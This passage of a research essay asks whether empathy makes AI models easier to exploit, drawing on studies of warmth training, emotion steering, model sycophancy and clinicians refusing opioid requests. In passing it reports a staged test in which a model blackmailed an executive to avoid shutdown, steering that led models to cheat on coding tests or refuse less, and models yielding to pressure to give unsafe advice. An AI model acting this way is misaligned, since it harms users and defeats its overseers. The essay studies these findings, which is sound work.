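Ibrahim and colleagues also gave both versions of each model AdvBench, a standard set of plainly harmful requests. The warm models refused about as often as the originals. Warmth training made it easier for users to get a model to endorse something false, but not noticeably easier to get its help with obvious harm.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the weakness view, but it doesn't cover the most important cases. The researchers describe adding emotional statements only to the four sets of questions, so they don't seem to have tested the warm models with a sad story followed by a harmful request. The requests in AdvBench are also harmful no matter who makes them. A request for a sister's hidden address is harmful only if the story behind it is false, and a model that has become more willing to accept false claims could well be easier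 to fool with that kind of request.

The training data may also have preserved the models' refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately chose about a sixth of their conversations from those in which ChatGPT had declined or been unable to do something. The models were therefore trained on many warm refusals, which a company building a companion chatbot might not think to include.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, show how much the choice of training data can matter. They trained four small models on EmpatheticDialogues, a widely used collection of sympathetic conversations, and tested them with 300 harmful requests. Compliance rose from 40 to 75 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, from 60 to 88 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 37 to 59 per cent in SmolLM3-3B. It fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B, which had complied with 94 per cent before the training.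 When they instead used ChatGPT replies rewritten to be warm, much as Ibrahim and colleagues had done, compliance rose in two of the four models. Warmth may not be responsible for all of the increase, because earlier research had found that training on ordinary, unemotional data can also weaken refusals, and Cheung and Yang did not include a cold version for comparison.

They also found that they could avoid it by rewriting the users' messages to be blunt, sceptical and uncooperative, and the replies to be warm but calming. Training on these conversations reduced harmful answers in all four models, which still sounded warmer than the originals. Rewriting only the users' messages also made the models safer, but they sounded no warmer than the originals.

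Most friendly conversations may teach a model kindness and compliance together, whereas conversations in which an assistant stays kind to a hostile user without giving in teach it that kindness doesn't require compliance. This supports the view that a model can be caring without giving in, at least in its manner.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

A warm tone reveals little about what happens inside a model. In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal patterns corresponding to 171 emotions, and that some of these patterns affect its behavior.

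Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes how they found the patterns. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each about a character who feels one of the emotions, without using the emotion's name. As a model reads a story, its activity at each word or word fragment is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over all the stories about one emotion, starting from the fiftieth fragment, by which point the emotion is usually clear. They then subtracted the average for all the emotions:

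pattern for "desperate" = average activity for "desperate" − average activity for all 171 emotions

Finally, they removed whatever the pattern shared with the main variations in emotionally neutral text. Researchers can measure how strongly the remaining pattern is present when the model reads or writes something new.

The model's emotion patterns respond to meaning. As the dose of the painkiller Tylenol a user reported taking rose from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and "calm" grew weaker, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. When a user said that everything was terrible, the "loving" pattern activated just before a sympathetic reply. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* explains that in stories with several characters, the model represented each one's emotions separately, so a pattern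 isn't necessarily about the model itself.

To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model was working, a method called steering. In one staged test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. Strengthening "desperate" increased the rate, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. This was an early, unreleased version of the model, and the released one rarely behaves this way. In programming tasks that the model could not pass honestly, strengthening "desperate" led to more cheating, sometimes while the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

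The positive emotions are more relevant to emotional appeals. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with inaccurate statements, according to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*. Weakening them reduced this sycophancy but made the model harsher. A user's distress activates "loving", so a sad story might make a model more agreeable. But the researchers observed the activation and the increased agreement separately, and neither involved a harmful request.

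Making a model less emotional isn't an obvious remedy, either. Strengthening "calm" made blackmail less likely but flattery more likely. Some negative patterns may also be useful. "Angry" became active when someone asked the model to help keep young, poor users spending, which is the kind of reaction that people who hold the safeguard view would want. However, the reports don't show that the pattern affected the model's answer.

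None of this shows that Claude feels anything. Nicole Rust, who wrote the Transmitter article, compares this use of "emotion" to the use of "memory" for a laptop, which stores and retrieves pictures without any experience of remembering. Anthropic also says the patterns aren't evidence of subjective experience.

Similar patterns also exist in models that were never trained to act as an assistant. Hollowell repeated the first part of the study with a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had only been pretrained. The emotions were arranged in much the same way, mainly from unpleasant to pleasant, and much of that arrangement was already present in how the model represents single words before it considers their context. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found the same main dimension in two smaller models. A model that learns to predict human writing evidently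 needs to keep track of emotions, no matter whose they are. Neither replication tested steering, so the results on blackmail and cheating still come from one company's model.

### Agitation and refusal

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering three smaller models affects their refusals. They steered along valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated), two dimensions psychologists often use to classify emotions, rather than along individual emotions.

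Arousal had the more consistent effect. A moderate increase reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused from 87 to 60 per cent, and an equal decrease raised it to 94 per cent. Higher arousal also made the model agree more often with users' political opinions. Lower arousal made it refuse many more harmless requests too, so it was not a solution. Two Qwen models showed effects in the same direction but needed much stronger steering. This steering requires access to the model's internal activity, so someone who only types messages to a chatbot can't do it.

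Sun and colleagues attribute the effect more to vocabulary than to caring. Llama's refusals usually begin with "I can't", and the model represents typical refusal words as more subdued and unpleasant than words such as "Yes" and "Here", which begin many helpful answers. Making the model more agitated therefore makes the second group more probable, and an answer that begins helpfully tends to continue that way. When the researchers stopped the model from adjusting the probabilities of 21 such words as it wrote, refusals fell from 87 to 26 per cent without any steering. Doing the same with 21 random words had no effect.

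This may help explain why stressful stories slightly weakened refusals in one experiment while upset users got more refusals in another. Sun and colleagues found that negative emotional phrases placed before a request moved the model towards the unpleasant, subdued end of the scale and made refusals more common. A story about an ambush is also unpleasant, but it may raise the model's arousal instead. To test this, researchers would have to measure arousal for both kinds of text in the same model.

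The results of the two steering studies also seem to conflict. Strengthening "calm" increased sycophancy in Claude, but lowering arousal reduced it in Llama. Calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal, so perhaps the pleasantness made Claude more sycophantic. But the studies used different models and tests, and changing valence alone did not consistently affect sycophancy in Llama.

### Four meanings of empathy in AI

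People who disagree about whether empathy makes an AI system exploitable may have different changes in mind. The earlier formula gave a system one level of care for everybody. It is more useful here to separate the weight a system gives to the user's welfare, *u*, from the weight it gives to other people's, *w*. It then grants a request when

*uB* − *wH* > *K*

where *B* is the apparent benefit to the user, *H* the apparent harm to others and *K* the strength of any rule against the request.

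| What "empathy" may mean | What it changes | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| A warm style | The wording of answers | More errors and agreement; mixed results for refusals |
| Accurate reading of emotion | The estimates of *B* and *H* | Whether models represent emotions, but not whether better readers are easier to exploit |
| Weight given to the user's welfare | *u* | Not tested separately |
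| Weight given to everyone's welfare | *u* and *w* together | Not tested separately |

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the first of these in their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Their instructions asked GPT-4o to "transform only the style" by reassuring users and validating their feelings. They did not ask it to take anyone's interests more seriously. The resulting model sounded more like a close friend, but it failed to tell a user that the Earth is round, which a good friend would surely have done.

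A model that reads emotion well might be harder to exploit, because it could notice that a supposedly grieving user is oddly impatient for an address, or easier, because a well-written lie could affect it more. Michael Graziano's proposal to have machines attribute awareness to people would add a similar ability, but it wouldn't determine how the machine uses it.

The last two meanings have different consequences. Suppose no rule applies, so *K* is about zero, and the man looking for his former partner makes a request with *B* = 3 and *H* = 5. With equal weights of 1, the system refuses because 3 − 5 is negative. If *u* doubles and *w* does not, the total is 6 − 5 and the system gives him the address. If both double, the total is 6 − 10 and the system refuses more firmly. But if he persuades the system that she wants to hear from him, so that *H* seems to be 2, the system helps him in all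 three cases.

Steering doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. It changes which emotion is active in the model. A model in which "loving" is active doesn't necessarily give more weight to anyone's welfare, just as a novelist who describes a loving mother doesn't necessarily care more about the reader.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that presents both true and false pleas to models that differ only in concern. Researchers could run one with four copies of the same model. They would leave the first unchanged, train the second on examples in which the assistant puts the user first, and train the third on examples in which it counts everyone's welfare equally. All the examples would use the same neutral tone, so that the copies learned to make different choices without learning to sound different. The fourth copy would learn a warm tone with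 no change in its choices.

The researchers would then have to check that the training had worked, because a model can learn to talk about other people's welfare without giving it any weight. They could have each copy divide money or time between a user and strangers in situations that were not in its training, and estimate *u* and *w* from its choices.

Next, every copy would receive the same requests alone, with a dull story, and with a plea as long as the story. The pleas could follow the method of Miao and colleagues, who used six kinds of emotional expression with eight wordings each and kept some wordings back for the final test. This makes a result less likely to depend on one odd phrase.

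A true plea and a false one can be worded identically, so the experiment would need to give the model something to check, such as a hospital record that supports the story in half the cases and contradicts it in the rest. Some further cases should have no record, since real chatbots often can't check anything. In those cases, the model can at best follow a policy that suits the likely share of liars and the harm they could do.

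Besides counting refusals, the researchers would need to record how often each copy helped liars, how often it turned honest people away, whether it opened the record, and whether it offered something like forwarding a letter, which would help an honest brother but be of little use to a stalker.

If the weakness view is right, the concerned copies would help more liars, perhaps even after reading a record that contradicted the story. If the safeguard view is right, the copy that counted everyone's welfare would help fewer liars than the unchanged copy, especially with requests that no rule covers. If caring and giving in are separate, concern should make little difference once a model has read the record. It would be hard for this third view to explain a concerned model that stopped opening the record.

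The experiment would have to be large. Suppose a plea raises harmful compliance from 2 to 3 per cent in a model trained to care more about people, but leaves the unchanged model at 2 per cent. Researchers would need nearly 7,000 conversations in each of the four conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, and more if many conversations repeated the same few requests. That is feasible, since Meincke and colleagues ran 126,000 conversations in their persuasion study. Training a model to care more about people without also changing how it talks to them would probably be much harder.

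## How clinicians refuse patients they sympathise with, as a model for AI

Doctors often have to respond to true and false pleas that sound alike. A patient may report back pain and ask for an opioid, a painkiller in the same family as morphine. No test measures pain, so the doctor depends largely on what the patient says. Most people who ask are in pain. Some are addicted to the drug and may also be in pain, and a few want to sell it. Doctors call it "drug-seeking" when a patient tries to get drugs they don't medically need. An opioid can lead to addiction or a fatal overdose, but refusing one may leave somebody in severe pain.

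### When a patient names a drug

McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) tested how much asking for a drug by name changes what doctors prescribe. They showed 192 American primary care physicians a five-minute video of an actor playing a patient with symptoms of sciatica, pain that usually runs from the lower back down one leg. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw a patient who only asked for help with the pain. The others saw a patient with the same symptoms who mentioned taking a spouse's leftover oxycodone, a strong opioid, the night before and being amazed at how well it worked. Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues (2017), in *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, used the same interviews to find out which patients the physicians suspected of drug seeking. The table combines the results.

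| What the physician said | Patient mentioned oxycodone | Patient asked for help with pain |
|---|---|---|
| Would prescribe oxycodone | 20% | 1% |
| Would prescribe any opioid | 66% | 55% |
| Listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis | 21% | 3% |

The difference in the middle row could be due to chance, so the request mainly shifted prescriptions from weak opioids to strong ones. U.S. Pharmacist reports a similar effect for Celebrex, a non-opioid painkiller. About half the physicians prescribed it to patients who asked for it by name, and about a quarter prescribed it to patients who didn't. Pity can't easily explain these differences, because the patients described the same pain whether or not they named a drug.

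Physicians who suspected drug-seeking were about as likely to prescribe an opioid as those who did not. Of the 23 who listed it as a possibility, 14 (61 per cent) would have prescribed one. Only seven of the 23 said they would ask about past substance abuse, so at least seven would have prescribed an opioid without asking.

Physicians mostly relied on whether the story seemed to fit. When the researchers interviewed those who had heard the patient mention oxycodone, 52 brought up drug-seeking. Two of them thought it was the most likely explanation, and neither would prescribe an opioid. Of the other 50, 34 said the patient seemed truthful, based on the symptoms, the patient's manner and sometimes the patient's job. "Perhaps I'm gullible, but I believed his story," said one, who had just mentioned that the patient was a vice president, which a liar could also claim.

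Thirteen of those 50 physicians would not have prescribed any opioid, and nine of the 13 said the patient seemed truthful. Evidently doctors can refuse a patient they believe, so a refusal doesn't have to imply that the patient is lying.

Doctors can also give in to patients without changing their minds about the facts. CIDRAP's *Study finds patient pressure can sway antibiotic prescribing* describes an experiment in which doctors read about a patient who had either high or low expectations of getting antibiotics. Both groups of doctors put the chance of a bacterial infection, the only kind that antibiotics treat, at about 40 per cent. But those who read about high expectations were more willing to prescribe, much as the agitated players in the rigged computer game were more willing to buy. This is further evidence that checking whether a story is true may not be enough.

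### The doctor's own feelings

Refusing can be unpleasant for the doctor. *Self-Reported Practices and Emotions in Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Noncancer Pain* surveyed roughly 600 German physicians. When a patient with back pain asked for a higher opioid dose, 43 per cent reported negative feelings. About a quarter felt pressured, a quarter helpless and slightly fewer angry. Physicians with such feelings had 1.7 times the odds of prescribing ultrafast-acting fentanyl, a very strong opioid, against the guidelines. The survey can't show that the feelings came first. But feeling pressured or helpless is more like personal distress than concern for the patient, and a prescription ends that distress as soon as the patient leaves.

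One way to avoid being overwhelmed is to feel less. *Empathy in Clinical Practice* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which physicians and other people watched videos of hands and feet being pricked by needles or touched with cotton buds. The needles activated regions involved in pain in the other viewers, but regions involved in attention and self-control in the physicians. Jean Decety and colleagues then recorded the electrical activity of physicians' brains as they looked at the same material. According to *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns*, other people's brains responded differently to the needles than to the cotton buds, both early and late, but the physicians' brains showed neither response. The early response normally appears about a tenth of a second after the picture, so physicians seem to damp their reaction almost at once.

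These experiments measured something close to affective empathy and didn't test whether the physicians cared about the people in the videos. They suggest that people can learn to work near pain without sharing it, as the third view requires. But the same review calls this damping a possible "double-edged sword" and cites studies in which medical staff were worse than others at recognising expressions of pain. Doctors who have learned to damp their response may therefore fail to notice when a patient is really suffering.

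### A sympathetic refusal, step by step

Suppose the patient in the video is a lorry driver, and his doctor doesn't think oxycodone is the right treatment. She can start by acknowledging that his pain sounds severe and that driving all day must make it worse. This doesn't commit her to anything, and it is the right thing to say to most people who tell her such a story.

She then examines him. Weak reflexes or pain when she lifts a straight leg are harder to fake than a story, although a normal examination doesn't prove that someone is lying. She would examine any patient with back pain, because fever, numbness or trouble controlling the bladder can point to something dangerous. An honest patient therefore has no reason to feel accused, and may benefit from the check. A donor who asks a sick woman for proof of her illness has no medical reason to ask.

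American doctors can also check independent records in state prescription monitoring databases, which list the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each person. The doctor could find that the driver had collected oxycodone from three other clinics that month. That would be a reason to ask him about it but not proof of fraud, since someone with badly treated pain may also go from clinic to clinic. An empty record also proves little. The patient in the video took his wife's tablets, which would appear under her name.

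The doctor then has to say no clearly. If she only suggests seeing how things go, the driver may leave expecting a prescription. She also gives a reason, preferably one about the drug. She can say that guidelines advise against routine opioids for recent, uncomplicated back pain because the risks are high and other treatments usually come first. That reason would apply to any patient with the same condition, so she doesn't have to decide whether this one is honest.

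A clinician who refuses a patient's request will probably get a lower rating, however well she handles it. Anthony Jerant and colleagues studied patients' requests in primary care and linked refusals to lower satisfaction, according to Medical Xpress' *Denying patient requests lowers physician ratings* (2017). If a clinic pays or promotes doctors according to those ratings, it rewards them for saying yes.

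Drawing mostly on research on antibiotics, Jerant suggests watchful waiting as a middle way between a flat no and an immediate yes. The doctor could give the driver an anti-inflammatory drug and advice on how to keep moving, book an appointment in a few days, and promise to reconsider if the pain hasn't eased. The appointment shows him that she has refused the drug he asked for without abandoning him, and it lets her see how he has done.

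Several physicians in the video experiment preferred to prescribe a small amount. One would have given a three-day supply of about 12 pills while waiting for a scan. This limits the harm if the patient is lying, but someone who gets 12 pills from each of ten doctors has 120. The compromise therefore works much better if each doctor checks the prescription database.

The evidence for this approach is uneven. Researchers have studied refusal and its effect on satisfaction, but none of these studies compared the full sequence with a blunt refusal and tracked patients' pain afterwards.

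### The cost of refusing the wrong person

Doctors who become more suspicious will refuse more people who are telling the truth. As American guidelines and policies on opioids tightened, prescribing fell, as intended. But some doctors reportedly stopped prescribing opioids altogether, even when the benefits to a patient might outweigh the risks, and some clinics turned away new patients who needed opioids. Journalists have called these patients opioid refugees.

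Refusal is most dangerous for people who already take opioids every day, because their bodies depend on the drug. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that stopping suddenly had led to withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide. Doctors who want to end a long-term prescription are therefore supposed to reduce the dose gradually, at a pace the patient can bear.

This complicates the earlier break-even calculation, which measured the good and harm of helping against what happens after a refusal. If a refusal sends an honest patient into withdrawal, helping does more good than it first appears to. Helping a liar may also do less harm, since a man who invents back pain because he is addicted might otherwise buy something more dangerous from a dealer.

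Doctors don't believe all patients equally. Research in the United States has repeatedly found that doctors are less likely to give opioids to Black patients than to white patients with similar pain. In the video experiment, however, physicians suspected white patients more often. Of the 64 physicians who saw each group, 13 listed drug-seeking for a white patient, compared with five for a Black patient and five for a Hispanic one. That difference fell just short of statistical significance once Fischer and colleagues adjusted for other factors, and McKinlay and colleagues found that race didn't affect whether physicians granted the request. Physicians may be fairer when they know researchers are watching than they are on a busy afternoon. In any case, a doctor who goes by whether a patient seems honest has more room for prejudice than one who examines every patient and looks up every record.

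### What a chatbot has to work with

A chatbot usually has only the user's account to go on. It can't examine anyone, and it can't look up records unless a hospital or pharmacy has given it access. Thirteen of the 50 physicians who were unsure about drug-seeking or decided against it said it was important to know the patient, but a chatbot may have no record of the user before that day. A doctor with doubts can also ask a colleague to see the patient.

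Developers can fill some of these gaps by passing difficult cases to a person or letting the model see an account's earlier requests. For most developers, that history is the closest equivalent to a prescription database, but a determined user can open another account, much as a patient can cross into another state.

A model has advantages over a doctor when refusing requests. A patient refused by one doctor can look for a more obliging one, but a developer can give every copy of a model the same rule, whatever the user's status. The answers may still differ, because models respond to how a request is worded. A model also doesn't get tired or have a waiting room full of patients.

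A model can still give in to pressure even though it never gets tired. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) gave 20 models 600 scripted conversations in which a patient held an unsafe belief about their health. After the opening question, the patient pushed back four times, citing personal experience, then friends and family, then articles or videos, and finally demanding that the model agree. The table shows how often the models agreed.

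| The patient's message | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|
| Opening question | 5.9% |
| Personal experience | 58.5% |
| Friends and family | 39.0% |
| Articles or videos | 73.4% |
| Demand for agreement | 75.7% |

Nearly half the answers in the middle of the conversation were noncommittal, so the dip there was not a recovery. Most models evidently had the safe advice available, since they gave it at first. Telling them not to flatter the patient reduced unsafe agreement over the whole conversation from about 58 to 44 per cent. Many of the models were small or old, and the best of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, agreed in 22 per cent of its answers. By the fifth message, much of the text the model is continuing consists of arguments for saying yes, though tiredness plays no part.

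Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the clinician's in *SycoEval-EM*. They told 19 models to act as a helpful, empathetic doctor and gave them the relevant medical guidelines. Another model played a patient who spent ten exchanges pressing for something the guidelines advised against: an opioid for recent back pain, antibiotics for a viral infection, or a brain scan for a migraine. The models gave in on opioids in 27 per cent of conversations, on antibiotics in 38 per cent and on scans in 44 per cent. GPT-5 refused every opioid and antibiotic but ordered the scan about half the time. Peng and colleagues suggest that models learn more about overdoses than about the vaguer harms of an unnecessary scan.

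The patient used a different tactic in each set of conversations. Expressing fear worked in 36 per cent of the conversations where it was tried, about as often as citing supposed studies or simply insisting. When the patient wanted opioids, fear was the least successful tactic, at 22 per cent, although this figure rests on only 95 conversations. As in the earlier experiments on persuasion, distress did not sway the models more than other tactics did.

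The choice of model mattered far more than the tactic. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini never did in 75 conversations each, although all the models had the same instruction to be empathetic. The three models that judged the conversations also rated every refusal by those two as appropriate, meaning that it addressed the patient's worry and offered an explanation, another treatment or advice on what to watch for. These ratings may have been too generous, since two physicians who read a sample of 95 conversations from all the models found fewer appropriate refusals than the judges. Peng and colleagues didn't measure how kind the refusals were. Still, the results suggest that a system told to be empathetic can resist pressure from patients.

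### How people react to a model's refusal

Models often refuse less tactfully than a good doctor would. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the refusals. Seventy per cent gave an ethical reason, usually that the request was harmful or wrong. Another 23 per cent gave no reason, and only 6 per cent cited the model's own rules. In early 2024, more than 90 per cent of refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study included an apology, but by early 2026 hardly any did. But 39 per cent of refusals offered some safer help, as a doctor does when she suggests another treatment.

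Expressions of sympathy were rare. They were most common when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, but about 40 per cent of those refusals still described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that people making such requests may already feel ashamed, and that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Sympathy can also sound insulting, as when someone asked how to injure a person with a knife and one model recommended that they see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others.

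A doctor who cites a guideline avoids this problem, because the guideline applies to everybody. A model could likewise say that it doesn't give out private addresses to anyone. An honest brother looking for his sister might find that easier to accept than a lecture about stalking. Li and colleagues studied only what models write, so their work doesn't show how users would react to either response.

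In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 Americans questions to put to a chatbot, each with an imaginary motive, innocent or malicious, and had them rate prewritten answers. People disliked flat refusals most. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested a safer topic did somewhat better. The best-rated refusals gave general information without any usable detail, and lowered ratings of helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. The motive made little difference to the ratings.

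Developers should be careful about copying that last kind of answer exactly. Zheng and colleagues defined it as one that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague and never openly refuses. A doctor who did this would mislead her patient, who might believe he had received a full answer. A model could instead give the general information and say plainly what it is leaving out. The researchers didn't test that version, and their participants only played a role in a single exchange.

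Giving reasons may help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a chatbot's responses to 18 general questions. When two responses were refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The chatbot refused because it lacked reliable information, not because the request was harmful, so the results may not fully apply to refusals of harmful requests. Still, they suggest that if a model refuses too many harmless requests from upset users, explaining why may not make up for it.

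People in this experiment also preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a model, like a doctor, was right to refuse. A developer that trains a model mainly on users' ratings risks the same mistake as a clinic that pays doctors based on patient reviews.

A small case shows how the doctor's steps might carry over. A student tells a chatbot that his grandmother died on Sunday and that he has an essay due on Friday. He asks it to write a sick note from a doctor he has never seen. A sympathetic refusal could read:

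> I'm sorry about your grandmother. It must be hard to think about an essay this week. I won't write a note in a doctor's name, because it would be a forgery, and if the university found out, you'd be in much worse trouble than for a late essay. I can help you ask for more time, though. Universities often give extensions after a death in the family. Here's an email you could send your tutor today.

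A short, honest email would follow, asking for an extension and for details of any form or document the university needs.

The model can't check whether the grandmother has died, so it doesn't ask for proof. It leaves that to the university, which can request a document. A polite email may solve an honest student's problem, and a student who invented the death gets only one he could have written himself. The reason for refusing is true whether or not the student is lying.

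He may write back that the tutor is strict and that he will fail the course. The model can respond by making the email stronger or suggesting that he also contact the university's student support service. Nothing in his reply makes a forged note a better idea, so the model should still refuse to write one. It can't call him on Friday, as a doctor might, but it can invite him to come back with the tutor's reply. The model should refuse even though an honest student will be worse off if the tutor says no than if the forgery had worked.
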